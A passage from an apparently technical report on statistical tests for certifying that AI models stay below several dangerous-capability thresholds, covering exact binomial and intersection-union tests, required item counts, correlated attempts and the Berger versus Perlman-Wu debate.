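A developer might set a limit of 20% on the total cyber score and limits of 30% on its two parts, cryptography and web security, with 20 items each. Under exact tests, the model passes if it has at most 2 successes on each part and at most 3 in total. The covariance of the three scores is singular because the total is the exact sum of the parts, but the joint test is still valid because each test limits its own error.

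The cut-off for the total assumes that every item has the same chance of success. Here, unequal rates make a false pass less likely. A model that solves 40% of cryptography tasks and no web-security tasks averages 20%, but solves 3 items or fewer only 1.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for a model that solves 20% of each.

The quasi-likelihood ratio is undefined for these three scores, and adding more items would not help. The developer could make the covariance matrix invertible by leaving out the total, but this would also remove the limit on the total. A model with a true rate of 25% on both parts would then satisfy the two remaining limits while exceeding the limit on the total.

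Chen and Szroeter's test can handle the total because each success raises both the part and the total. Appendix C of their paper gives the conditions under which this is enough.

### The conditions in Chen and Szroeter's Appendix C

The test divides a weighted sum of estimated margins by its standard deviation. The covariance matrix can be singular as long as this one sum still varies. In large samples, the condition is

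$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_j d_j\,\theta_j\,\sqrt{T}\,\hat\mu_j\Big)>0$$

whenever at least one inequality binds or fails. Here $\theta_j$ is a positive weight, usually one divided by the standard deviation of that margin, and $d_j$ is zero for a slack inequality, $\Psi(0)$ for a binding one and 1 for a violated one. The uniform guarantee needs a stronger version. For all inequalities within some fixed distance of binding, the variance of the sum must stay above a positive floor that is the same for every data distribution the null allows.

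Two capabilities with a correlation of 1, both at their thresholds, satisfy the condition. If each margin is scaled to have a variance of 1, the sum of the two margins has a variance of $1+1+2=4$. If the correlation were −1, the variance would be $1+1-2=0$ and the condition would fail.

Appendix C checks three examples:

- **Returns to scale.** The coefficients on capital and labour must be non-negative and add up to at most 1. The margins are $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $1-\beta_1-\beta_2$. They always add up to 1, so the matrix is singular. For the same reason, all three margins cannot be zero at once. At most two inequalities bind, and the sum of their estimates still varies.
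- **An interval with known ends.** A quantity $\beta$ must lie between $l$ and $u$. The margins $\beta-l$ and $u-\beta$ have a correlation of −1, but if the ends differ, $\beta$ can't be at both. If $l=u$, both inequalities bind and the errors cancel exactly.
- **An interval with estimated ends.** The data give estimates of the two limits, as when some values in an average are missing. If the limits can be arbitrarily close together, their errors may become almost identical, and the errors in the two margins then almost cancel.

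The remedy for cancellation is to give one margin a slightly different weight, multiplying it by $1+\varepsilon$ for some non-zero $\varepsilon$ chosen in advance. In the example with estimated ends, if $\rho$ is now the correlation between the two estimated limits, the variance of the sum becomes proportional to

$$\varepsilon^2+2(1+\varepsilon)(1-\rho),$$

which never falls below $\varepsilon^2$. This restores the guarantee against false alarms, but at a cost in power. Suppose $l=u$ and the true value is two standard errors away. By the paper's power formula, the test detects the difference 64% of the time if it lies on the favoured side and about 0.01% of the time on the other. Capability thresholds are unlikely to need this remedy, since they set only upper limits.

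These results concern large samples. Appendix C verifies the conditions of theorems about the limit as the number of observations grows, and it gives no error rate for 40 items. The paper's simulations do not give one either. They used 250 observations, and none of the true covariance matrices was singular, because the correlations between neighbouring estimates were −0.5, 0 or 0.5.

With a small sample, the rule for a zero denominator can give the wrong answer. Suppose the evaluator fixes the weights in advance and estimates the variances from the data, and a model solves all 40 cyber items but no biology or autonomy items. Every estimated variance is zero, so $Q_2=0$, the rule sets $Q=1$, and the test raises no alarm. If the model had solved only 39 cyber items, the test would have raised an alarm.

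Chen and Szroeter justify the rule by noting that $Q_2$ can be zero when every margin is clearly positive and has dropped out of the sum. Their conditions exclude a model with a true rate of 100%, and for any lower rate a perfect score becomes very unlikely as items are added. But with 40 items, a model with a true rate of 95% still gets a perfect score 13% of the time. Computing the standard errors at the threshold prevents this failure because they then stay above zero.

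### Repairs for statistics that need an inverse

The simplest repair is to add a small amount to the diagonal of the matrix, so that every combination of scores has some variance. Shi explains why tests of infinitely many inequalities often need something similar. The inequalities come in groups, each with its own covariance matrix. With infinitely many groups, some of these matrices can be arbitrarily close to singular, but the proofs require them all to stay at least a fixed distance from singular. Researchers therefore choose a group whose matrix is not singular and add a fixed multiple of that matrix to each of the others. They use the enlarged matrices only to weight the margins, and still simulate the estimation errors from the original covariances. With a suitable critical value, the false-alarm rate is then correct in large samples. The multiple must not shrink to zero as the data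 grow. For statistics that average over the inequalities, the effect of letting it shrink to zero is an open question.

Andrews and Barwick (2012), in *Inference for Parameters Defined by Moment Inequalities*, recommend a test whose statistic makes the addition only when necessary. This adjusted quasi-likelihood ratio, which they define in *Supplemental Material to Inference for Parameters Defined by Moment Inequalities* (2008), replaces the estimated covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ with

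$$\tilde\Sigma=\hat\Sigma+\max\{0.012-\det\hat\Omega,\;0\}\,\hat D,$$

where $\hat\Omega$ is the estimated correlation matrix and $\hat D$ is the diagonal part of $\hat\Sigma$. The determinant, $\det\hat\Omega$, is 1 for uncorrelated scores and 0 for a singular matrix. With two capabilities, the adjustment begins only when the correlation is stronger than about 0.994 in either direction. With ten capabilities and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the determinant is already 0.011, so the formula makes a small addition. They chose the constant 0.012 from numerical comparisons.

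When two capabilities are perfectly correlated and each is two standard errors over its threshold, the adjusted statistic is 3.98. A single capability two standard errors over would give 4, so the adjustment sensibly avoids counting the duplicate score twice. Andrews and Barwick prove that their test has the correct size in large samples for every correlation matrix, including singular ones. For the unadjusted statistic, the proof requires the matrix's determinant to stay above a fixed positive number.

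The theorem requires each score to have a positive variance, and the repair fails when an estimated variance is zero. The correlations involving that score are then undefined, and the corresponding entry of $\hat D$ is also zero, so the formula leaves the matrix singular. The theorem also assumes a common bound on how extreme the standardised scores can be. No such bound exists for yes-or-no items if their success rates can be arbitrarily close to zero.

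Chen and Szroeter considered a similar repair for their own test that would enlarge only the denominator of the test statistic. When the errors cancel, the numerator is also close to zero, so the ratio would tend to zero and the test would almost never raise an alarm. Unequal weights change both the numerator and the denominator, which keeps the ratio approximately normal.

Another option is a generalised inverse, which inverts the matrix only for combinations of scores that vary and leaves out the rest. This makes the weights jump abruptly at zero variance. A combination with a variance of 0.0001 gets a weight of 10,000, while one with a variance of exactly zero gets none. If a model solved every cyber item, a plug-in estimate of the cyber score's variance would be zero, and cyber would drop out of the statistic.

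Andrews and Guggenberger (2019), in *Identification- and singularity-robust inference for moment condition models*, use the estimated covariance matrix to find the combinations of scores that vary and build the test statistic from those. They add a separate rule that rejects the null if a combination with no variance differs at all from the value the null predicts. They warn that simply discarding redundant conditions can change the result, depending on which ones the analyst discards.

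Andrews and Guggenberger prove that their tests have the correct size in large samples, however close the covariance matrix is to singular. But the tests are for equalities, so the proof does not extend directly to capability thresholds. The added rule would also be unreliable in a small sample. Suppose the null is that a model's success rate is exactly 10%, and the evaluator tests it on 10 items. If the model fails them all, the estimated variance is zero and the observed rate is not 10%, so the rule rejects the null. This would happen 35% of the time when the null is true. The plug-in normal test makes the same error of treating an estimated variance of zero as certainty.

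A test based on the largest standardised excess does not require inverting the estimated covariance. Cattaneo and colleagues prove that a test of this kind controls false rejections in large samples even if the correlation matrix is singular. Their bound on how far the false rejection rate can exceed 5% is weaker when they allow for singularity. Ignoring logarithmic terms, halving that bound takes 16 times as much data in general, but four times as much if the matrix stays away from singularity.

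Their theory also requires a measure of effective sample size to grow without limit. This measure is roughly $\sqrt{N\pi(1-\pi)}/\log N$ for $N$ observations of an outcome with probability $\pi$. At a success rate of 5%, it is about 0.4 for 40 items and only 1.7 for 4,000. The theorem gives no minimum value, but 40 items are clearly far from the large-sample conditions it assumes.

With only a few capabilities, an evaluator who wants an alarm doesn't need the covariance matrix. In the running example, the Bonferroni alarm goes off at 15 or more successes on any capability. This cut-off comes from the binomial distribution, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5% with 40 items per capability, whether or not the capabilities share items.

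## How many test items does a joint certificate need?

The exact binomial test keeps the false-pass rate at or below 5% with any number of items. But with very few items it does so by failing every model, and with a few more it still fails most safe ones. A developer planning an evaluation therefore needs to know how many items make a pass possible and how many make a safe model likely to pass.

### The smallest set on which a model can pass

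The best result a developer can hope for is that the model solves nothing. A model exactly at the threshold $c$ fails all $n$ independent items with probability $(1-c)^n$, and the test can accept a score of zero only if this probability is at most the level $\alpha$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\ln(1-c)$, which is negative, gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln\alpha}{\ln(1-c)}.$$

For a 10% threshold and a 5% level, the right-hand side is 28.4, so the model must fail at least 29 items without passing any. For low thresholds, the minimum is close to $3/c$, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

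| Threshold | Items needed if the model solves none | Items needed if it solves one | Three separate sets, none solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 | 42 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 87 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 897 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 8,985 |

A better analysis of the same items cannot lower this minimum. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which concerns object detection in self-driving cars, derives the same bound for every test that is valid for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1 and in which fewer bad outcomes never count as weaker evidence of safety.

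The test set for each capability in a joint certificate has to meet its own minimum size. Sets of 40 items are large enough for thresholds of 20% and 10%, but a 5% threshold needs 59 items.

Even a model well below the threshold will often fail on a set of the minimum size. If its true rate is a fraction $f$ of a low threshold, it solves no items, and so passes, with probability about $0.05^f$. This is 22% for a model at half the threshold and 47% for one at a quarter. With three independent sets, a model at a quarter of each threshold would be certified only about 11% of the time. A developer who expects a few successes should therefore plan for a larger set and a cut-off above zero.

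### How often a safe model passes

The developer can calculate the chance of a pass before running any tests by putting an assumed true rate into the same binomial sum that sets the cut-off. *Available Guardrails* (2026) shows how to do this for a closely related certificate on the error rate of a model that may decline to answer.

In the running example, the 64% chance of a joint pass for a model with a true rate of 5% assumes independent results. If the developer knows nothing about how the results depend on each other, the model's 86% chance of clearing each threshold still gives a lower limit, by the inequality behind Berger's second theorem:

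$$P(\text{pass}) \ge 1 - 3\times(1-0.862) = 0.59.$$

In the worst case, the model never fails two tests in the same evaluation. Dependence between the tests can therefore lower the developer's chance of earning the certificate by at most five percentage points here, and it can raise that chance by as much as 22.

The next table repeats the calculation for other set sizes. Except for the 40-item row, each row gives the smallest set size that allows the cut-off shown.

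| Items per capability | Cut-off | Clears one threshold | Clears three, independent results | Clears three, worst dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 49% | 12% | 0% |
| 22 | 1 | 70% | 34% | 9% |
| 30 | 2 | 81% | 54% | 44% |
| 37 | 3 | 89% | 70% | 66% |
| 40 | 3 | 86% | 64% | 59% |
| 44 | 4 | 93% | 81% | 80% |
| 57 | 6 | 98% | 93% | 93% |

A developer is better off with 37 items per capability than with 40. The cut-off is 3 for every set size from 37 to 43, so the extra items give the model more chances to succeed without allowing it any more successes. At 44 items the cut-off rises to 4, and the chance of a joint pass is 81%, compared with 64% at 40 items. The size of each test, meaning its maximum chance of wrongly passing a model, also rises from 2.8% to 4.4%, still within the evaluator's agreed 5%. A developer with 40 items per capability would do well to write four more for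 each, provided they settle the number before seeing any results.

The required number of items grows quickly as the true rate approaches the threshold. If the model's true rate is 10% on each capability instead of 5%, an 80% chance of a joint pass requires about 125 items per capability.

This difficulty also arose with a much larger set of questions in *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests language models on current Australian clinical policy. It tests whether the best model scores at least 95%. GPT-6 Astra Pro answered 127 of 137 questions correctly, or 92.7%, with a confidence interval from 87.1% to 96.0%. The interval includes both the 95% threshold and an earlier threshold of 90%, so the result is inconclusive for both. If the model kept scoring 92.7%, it would take about 350 questions to show that it was below 95%.

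### How the number of capabilities enters

Zhang and colleagues give a general formula for the number of items. Their test uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded scores is likely to be from its true value. For yes-or-no items, the model clears threshold $j$ if

$$\hat p_j + r \le c_j, \qquad r=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

Suppose the model's true rate is below the threshold by a margin $\gamma_j = c_j - p_j$. It then clears the threshold unless its observed rate exceeds its true rate by more than $\gamma_j - r$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of this is at most $\exp[-2n(\gamma_j-r)^2]$. If the developer accepts a total chance $\beta$ of failing a safe model, each of the $K$ capabilities can have a share of $\beta/K$. Solving for $n$ gives

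$$n_j \ge \frac{1}{2\gamma_j^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)}+\sqrt{\ln(K/\beta)}\right)^2.$$

Halving the margin quadruples the number of items, but the number of capabilities appears only inside a logarithm. The division by $K$ applies to the chance of failing a safe model, not to $\alpha$, which limits false passes.

For thresholds of 20%, true rates of 5% and an 80% chance of a joint pass, the formula can be compared with the exact test, assuming independent results for the latter:

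| Capabilities | Items per capability, formula | Items per capability, exact test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 30 |
| 3 | 254 | 44 |
| 10 | 306 | 63 |

Both columns grow slowly, but the total rises steeply because each capability needs its own set of items. Under the exact test, the total is 30 items for one capability and 630 for ten.

The formula is a sufficient condition, and Zhang and colleagues say it may be conservative. It requires several times too many items here because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance a score between 0 and 1 can have, while scores vary much less when success rates are near zero. The gap widens as thresholds fall. With three thresholds of 1% and true rates of 0.25%, the formula requires about 101,000 items per capability, while the exact test gives an 85% chance of a joint pass with 1,049. The formula is more useful for showing how the requirement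 grows, or for graded scores to which the binomial distribution does not apply.

### Which interval method suits a one-sided guarantee?

Most advice on small evaluations concerns error bars for a reported score. In the most relevant experiment, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 100%. They simulated 200 evaluations of each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), 80,000 in total, and repeated the whole process five times. They computed intervals for each evaluation by several methods and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate.

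The plug-in normal intervals fell short of the nominal coverage level at every sample size, and bootstrap intervals also did badly. Wilson's method, which computes the standard error at the rate under test, came close to the nominal level even in small samples. So did a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely beforehand.

These coverage rates are averages over all true rates, and they count misses at both ends of the interval. A certificate uses only the upper end, and it is wrong when that end falls below the threshold but the true rate does not. An average can hide a high rate of this error when the true rate is at the threshold.

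The table below gives the smallest test set on which each method would pass a model that solves no items. The false-pass rate for a model at the threshold is in brackets. The Jeffreys prior is another common prior for Bayesian intervals, and gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%.

| Threshold | Exact | Bayesian, uniform prior | Wilson | Bayesian, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 (4.4%) | 13 (5.5%) | 11 (8.6%) | 9 (13%) |
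| 10% | 29 (4.7%) | 28 (5.2%) | 25 (7.2%) | 18 (15%) |
| 1% | 299 (just under 5%) | 298 (just over 5%) | 268 (6.8%) | 191 (15%) |

The uniform prior gives almost the exact answer because it has the same effect as one extra failed item. After $x$ successes in $n$ items, the Bayesian probability that the true rate is at or above $c$ equals the chance of $x$ or fewer successes in $n+1$ items at a rate of $c$. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, similarly describes the Clopper-Pearson interval as the uniform-prior interval with the prior information removed.

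Thulin also calculated that the exact upper bound is, on average, further from the true rate than the Jeffreys bound by about $1/(2n)$, or 1.25 percentage points with 40 items. Dangerous-capability thresholds of 1% or 0.1% are in the region where approximate methods tend to make their worst errors, so statisticians who prefer those methods can't defend them here by arguing that few people need estimates near 0 or 100%. Thulin leaves the one-sided Wilson bound out of the comparison because it performs so poorly.

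Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly (2021), in *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, show that with 20 observations, the exact one-sided 97.5% bound commonly has coverage above 98.5%, while Wilson's coverage is closer to 97.5% but sometimes below it. They propose intervals whose coverage is correct on average over each narrow range of rates, though it may dip at individual rates. The mid-p method, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, meets this standard at the usual confidence levels. But its coverage may dip at the certificate's fixed threshold. With a 10% threshold, for example, the mid-p method would pass a score of zero on 22 items, which gives a false-pass rate of 9.8%.

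The exact test is also hard to improve on. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves that a test based on the count of bad outcomes has at least as much power, at every rate below the threshold, as any other procedure with at most $n$ trials and the same false-pass rate at the threshold. The proof allows the test to pass some borderline counts at random, so that its size is exactly 5%. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) states that the binomial test without randomisation is still the most powerful at its own size. It also tried two newer bounds on systems that check AI reasoning, and neither beat the exact bound in any of 21 settings. For a single threshold, a developer who wants more power without giving up the guarantee therefore mostly has to write more items.

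### Many attempts at few items

Writing a good test item can take an expert days, while running the model again takes little effort, so evaluators may be tempted to try each item several times and count every attempt.

Suppose a developer has 4 cyber items and runs the model on each one 10 times. The model either always solves an item or never does, and it can solve 20% of the items in the population, which puts it exactly at the threshold. The chance that it can solve none of the 4 is $0.8^4$, or 41%, and in that case it fails all 40 attempts. A developer who applied the 40-item cut-off of 3 would therefore pass this model 41% of the time. With 40 separate items, the chance of a zero score would be about 0.01%.

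If every item instead gave the model the same 20% chance on every attempt, 40 attempts at 4 items would be as good as 40 items. Real evaluations fall in between, and researchers describe where with the intraclass correlation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines it as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks, the rest being inconsistency on the same task. If it is $\rho$, then $N$ attempts at one item are worth

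$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent attempts. This never exceeds $1/\rho$, however often the model tries.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found a correlation of between 0.50 and 0.93 among language-model ratings of the same answer, so ten ratings gave as much information as between one and two independent ones.

Coding agents behave similarly. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small agent attempted each of 128 tasks eight times, four times in each of two sessions. It never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved 10, and had mixed results on the other 35. Variation within tasks was 34% of the variance that the binomial formula assumes, so the correlation between attempts at the same task was about 0.66. At that correlation, the 512 attempts in one session give about as much information about the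 wider population of tasks as one attempt at each of 172 separate tasks would. Unlimited attempts at the same 128 tasks would raise that number only to about 194.

The consistency of such results can be misleading. The agent's score had a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage points across sessions, less than the 1.75 points the binomial formula gives for 512 independent attempts. The 1.0-point figure is right for comparing two agents on the same tasks. For a certificate, the evaluator also has to account for variation in which tasks are drawn, and this raises the standard deviation to about 3 points.

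*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of code generation, recommends computing intervals by resampling whole problems and never pooling the runs. This helps with reported scores, but the interval has zero width when the model solves none of the problems.

An evaluator can avoid estimating the correlation by giving each item a single outcome, such as whether the model solved it at least once in ten attempts. The outcomes are independent if the items are, so the exact test applies with $n$ equal to the number of items. The rate of solving an item at least once in ten attempts is never below the single-attempt rate, so certifying that the ten-attempt rate is below a threshold also certifies the single-attempt rate. This test is stricter because the model has more chances to succeed, but it is more relevant if an attacker could also try ten times. Averaging the attempts on each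 item would not reduce the minimum number of items either, because the bound in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* applies to any score between 0 and 1, so four items cannot certify a model below 20% however many attempts it makes.

Published results do not always make the unit clear. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, by Bandana Kaur, examines the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. If the prompt is the unit, the 95% interval for the true rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users experience.

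### Families of related items

Different items can be related, just as repeated attempts are. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, or several tasks on one piece of vulnerable software. A model that can solve one item in such a group will tend to solve the others.

Using the formula above, Kaur calculates that if prompts come in families of 25 and the correlation within a family is only 0.1, the effective number of prompts is about 29% of the nominal number. Kaur warns that putting this reduced number into the binomial formula gives only a rough approximation, and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own success rate.

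The difference can be large for rare outcomes, for example when a model gives a harmful response to 1% of prompts and the test has 500 prompts in 20 families of 25.

| Assumption about the 500 prompts | Chance of no harmful response |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.7% |
| Beta-binomial, correlation 0.1 | 8% |
| Effective number of prompts in the binomial formula | 23% |
| Families all or nothing | 82% |

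A clean result would be strong evidence against a 1% rate if the prompts were independent, but with a correlation of 0.1 between them, it no longer meets the 5% standard.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated families of related questions. In small samples, both the ordinary normal intervals and Miller's adjusted intervals missed their nominal coverage. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the families reached it at every sample size. That method had an advantage because the simulated data followed the model it assumed, and the coverage was again an average over true rates. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found that when the same person wrote several texts, accurate intervals required both reducing the sample to its effective size and correcting for the small number of people.

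The safest way to certify a model is to draw one item from each family. Alternatively, the evaluator can count a family as solved if the model solves any item in it, and apply the exact test to the families. If the families are independent and equal in size, this controls false passes however correlated the items within a family are, for the same reason as with repeated attempts. Certifying a model below 20% would take at least 14 families, and certifying it below 10% would take at least 29.

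### What a clean result can certify

The minimum set sizes matter most for harms that are rare but catastrophic. Of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed, seven are large enough to certify a limit of one harmful response in a hundred, but none is large enough for one in a thousand. A clean result on the largest suite gives an upper bound of 0.14%, or one in 701. Rarer harms need far more prompts:

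| Limit on the harm rate | Prompts needed, none harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

Kaur treats 100,000 independent prompts as the feasible maximum, so the test in the last row could not be run. For harms in that range, Kaur argues that developers should stop building larger benchmarks and say openly that a clean result cannot certify safety. The safety case would have to rest on other evidence.

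A more searching test can reduce the number of items needed for a harm to a feasible level. If expert attackers make an unsafe model misbehave in 90% of their campaigns and an acceptable one in 10% (rates Kaur chose for illustration), a single failed campaign is as informative as about 4,400 ordinary prompts aimed at a one-in-a-thousand harm. To use this argument, a developer would have to measure the attackers' success rate on a model known to be dangerous, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports this. A campaign of a hundred prompts still counts as one trial, because each prompt depends on the response to the one before.

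Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that too little data is also a problem for claims that models lack dangerous capabilities. They argue that evaluators readily produce evidence that a model can do something, but rarely produce rigorous evidence that it cannot do so at a rate relevant to policy. They applied exact tests and power curves to published results and concluded that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied. For example, if a model solves none of 10 items, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is still 26%.

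## Is there a valid test that passes more safe models?

The exact binomial test for a single threshold is hard to improve on, but the intersection-union test for several thresholds leaves more room for improvement because it comes close to its permitted error rate only for specialist models. Statisticians have built tests of the same size that give every safe model a higher chance of passing, and they have argued since the 1990s about whether anyone should use them.

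### Why the test is so strict near the corner

In the running example, a model exactly at all three thresholds almost never passes if the results are independent. The chance of passing changes smoothly with the true rates, so it is also tiny for a model slightly below every threshold. A model with a true rate of 15% on each capability should pass but does so only 0.2% of the time, less often than the specialist at the cyber threshold, which should fail but passes 2.8% of the time.

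Statisticians call a test biased if it passes some safe model less often than it passes some dangerous one. Berger (1988) notes in *Uniformly More Powerful Tests for Hypotheses Concerning Linear Inequalities and Normal Means* that some bias is unavoidable. Erich Lehmann proved in 1952 that in some problems of this kind, every test is biased unless it decides partly at random. But a 5% level allows a much higher false-pass rate at the corner than the intersection-union test has, so a better test could accept more results.

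The likelihood-ratio test, a standard general-purpose method, does not use the allowance either. It compares how well the data fit the best-fitting model outside the null with how well they fit the best-fitting model inside it. Let $\sigma_j$ be the known standard error of the observed rate for capability $j$, and let

$$z_j=\frac{c_j-\hat p_j}{\sigma_j}$$

be the number of standard errors by which that rate is below its threshold. Suppose the estimates are normal and independent and every $z_j$ is positive. The best-fitting safe model then has exactly the observed rates. The best-fitting dangerous model has the same rates except on the capability with the smallest $z_j$, where its rate is at the threshold. The comparison therefore depends only on the smallest $z_j$, and the 5% test passes a model if

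$$\min_j z_j \ge 1.645.$$

This is the intersection-union test. Berger credits Syoichi Sasabuchi with deriving it as the likelihood-ratio test in 1980, for correlated estimates as well.

Under various conditions, the intersection-union test is also the most powerful valid monotone test. A test is monotone if a model that passes would still pass with a lower score on any capability. In the running example, no valid monotone test can accept more results, because a test that did would pass too many specialists. To gain power, a test has to fail some results with lower scores than ones it passes.

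### Adding squares along the diagonal

Berger's construction builds on one by Lehmann. For two capabilities, each result is a point on a graph with the cyber $z$ on the horizontal axis and the biology $z$ on the vertical axis. The intersection-union test passes every result above and to the right of (1.645, 1.645). Berger's test also passes results in a chain of nine squares, joined at their corners, that runs down the diagonal to the origin, where both observed rates equal their thresholds.

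The edges of the squares are at 1.645, 1.28, 1.04 and so on down to 0, the values that a standard normal variable exceeds 5%, 10%, 15% and so on up to 50% of the time. They divide the positive values into ten bands, each with a probability of 5%. A model passes if both of its $z$ values are in the same band.

The case where the two results are independent shows why the size is still 5%. A model exactly at the cyber threshold passes only if its cyber $z$ is in the same band as its biology result, and the chance of that is at most 5% whatever the biology result is. If the model is over the cyber threshold, positive values of $z$ are less likely, so every band has a probability below 5%.

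At the corner, both values fall in a given band 0.25% of the time. There are ten bands, so the false-pass rate rises from 0.25% to 2.5%. The table shows how often each test passes models with equal margins on two independent capabilities.

| True margin below each threshold | Intersection-union test | Berger's test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (at both thresholds) | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| 1 standard error | 6.7% | 11% |
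| 2 standard errors | 41% | 43% |
| 3 standard errors | 83.2% | 83.5% |

The improvement is largest for models that usually fail under either test, and negligible for models with a good chance of passing. The tenfold increase in the first row is in false passes, because that model is dangerous.

With 40 items the gain is smaller still, because the counts are too coarse for ten bands. Applying the same idea to exact binomial probabilities adds only one passing result, exactly 4 successes on every capability. At a true rate of 20%, the probability of exactly 4 successes is 4.7%, which is within the limit, but the probability of exactly 5 is 8.5%. With three capabilities, the added result raises the chance of passing from 7.6% to 8.4% for a model with a true rate of 10% on each. For a model with a true rate of 5% on each, the chance is 64% and rises by less than 0.1 percentage points.

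In return, the evaluator has to assume something about how the scores depend on each other, which the intersection-union test never requires. If all three capabilities shared the same 40 items, the counts would be identical, and a model at 20% would pass whenever it solved 4 or fewer, which happens 7.6% of the time. The normal version with ten bands would do much worse, passing a model at both thresholds half the time, because two identical scores are always in the same band.

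Berger's proof covers independent estimates and some negatively correlated ones. With a positive correlation, the squares would raise the false-pass rate above 5%. Liu and Berger (1993), in *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities*, found a construction that also works for positive correlations. The published version (Liu and Berger, 1995) states the result for every covariance matrix that is known and nonsingular. Their new region is a narrow strip that touches the original one only at its corner and extends towards the origin. The strip cannot widen the original region along its edges, because this would let too many specialists pass.

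The strip becomes narrower as the correlation rises. Liu and Berger's figures for the 10% level show how much their test helps a model one standard error below both thresholds. It raises the model's chance of passing from 1.0% to 15.3% when the correlation between the scores is about −0.9, and from 18.1% to 22.4% when it is about 0.1. Shared items make scores positively correlated, so the method will probably help least on capability tests. For more than two capabilities, Liu and Berger pair them, apply a new test to each pair, and pass the model only if every pair passes.

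The covariance also has to be known, not estimated. When Berger estimated the variance from the data, a nominal 5% test had a size of 7.0% with 2 degrees of freedom and 5.35% with 10.

### Perlman and Wu's objection

Perlman and Wu (1999), in *The Emperor's New Tests*, argue that these tests are worse than the one they were meant to improve, because they treat weak evidence as strong. Suppose a developer tests cyber and biology with 400 items each, which gives a standard error of 2 percentage points at a 20% threshold. A model that scores 19% on both is only half a standard error below each threshold, yet Berger's test passes it. If its biology score were 10%, which is safer, the model would fail because the two $z$ values would be in different bands.

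Berger also describes a more powerful test that adds squares on the other side of the origin. At the 5% level, it would pass a model that scored 23% on both capabilities, even though both scores are over the threshold. Berger calls this test counterintuitive and probably only of theoretical interest. Perlman and Wu reply that the logical conclusion is to give up the goal of a less biased and more powerful test, since it leads to results like this.

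They also deny that the low false-pass rate at the corner is a defect. A model at both thresholds is easier to tell apart from a safe one than a specialist at a single threshold, so a sensible test should pass it less often. Similarly, in a test with one threshold, the false-pass rate falls below 5% as soon as the model exceeds the threshold, and nobody tries to raise it back to 5%. The new tests pass every dangerous model more often than the old one does, so they are not better overall if false passes matter even when their rate is below 5%.

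A small example from their paper shows that a valid test with the highest possible power can still favour a hypothesis that the data rule out. A number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 under the null hypothesis, and is always between 0.99 and 1 under the alternative. A test that rejects the null whenever the number is above 0.95 has a size of 5% and always detects the alternative. But if the number is 0.96, the test rejects the null in favour of the alternative, even though the alternative could not have produced that number.

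Perlman and Wu find the same fault in tests for generic drugs. Brown, Hwang and Munk proposed an unbiased test that is more powerful than the two one-sided tests procedure, but it can declare two drugs equivalent however noisy the data are. Schuirmann considered this unacceptable, and Perlman and Wu agree. They write that if the standard test seems too strict, "more observations are needed, not Better New Tests".

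### How far the defence applies to a certificate

Berger and Jason Hsu had defended the new tests in 1996, writing that size, power and unbiasedness are "more fundamental than 'intuition'". On this view, which goes back to Jerzy Neyman, a test is a rule for making decisions and should be judged by how often it errs over repeated use. Perlman and Wu side with Neyman's opponent Ronald Fisher, who held that a test measures the evidence in a particular set of data. Brown, Hwang and Munk partly conceded and suggested cutting off the part of their region where the data are noisiest. Lehmann told Perlman and Wu that he preferred the likelihood-ratio test for the problem of several thresholds, and believed that Neyman would have too.

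Fisher complained that Neyman's theory suited factories inspecting deliveries, not science. Certifying a model's capabilities is much closer to factory inspection than to scientific inference, so the defenders' case is stronger here than in most of the examples Perlman and Wu discuss. The false-pass guarantee holds whether or not the rule looks sensible.

But a rule that sometimes rewards higher dangerous-capability scores gives developers a bad incentive. Under the modified 40-item test, a model with counts of 4, 4 and 3 fails but would pass if it had solved one more autonomy item, so a developer could improve a model's chances of passing by making it better at autonomy tasks. It would also be hard to explain to the public why a model with counts of 4, 4 and 4 is certified when one with 4, 0 and 0 is not. A gain of less than one percentage point does not seem worth these problems.

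Perlman and Wu accept that the new tests could be reasonable in one situation, when an evaluator has good reason to think that no dangerous model is near the corner. Moderate scores on every capability would then be evidence of safety, since a dangerous model would have at least one very different score. Perlman and Wu doubt that many practitioners hold such a view. That assumption seems especially unsuitable for general-purpose AI models, which often improve at many tasks together and could plausibly approach several thresholds at once.

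### Can a more powerful test give coherent results?

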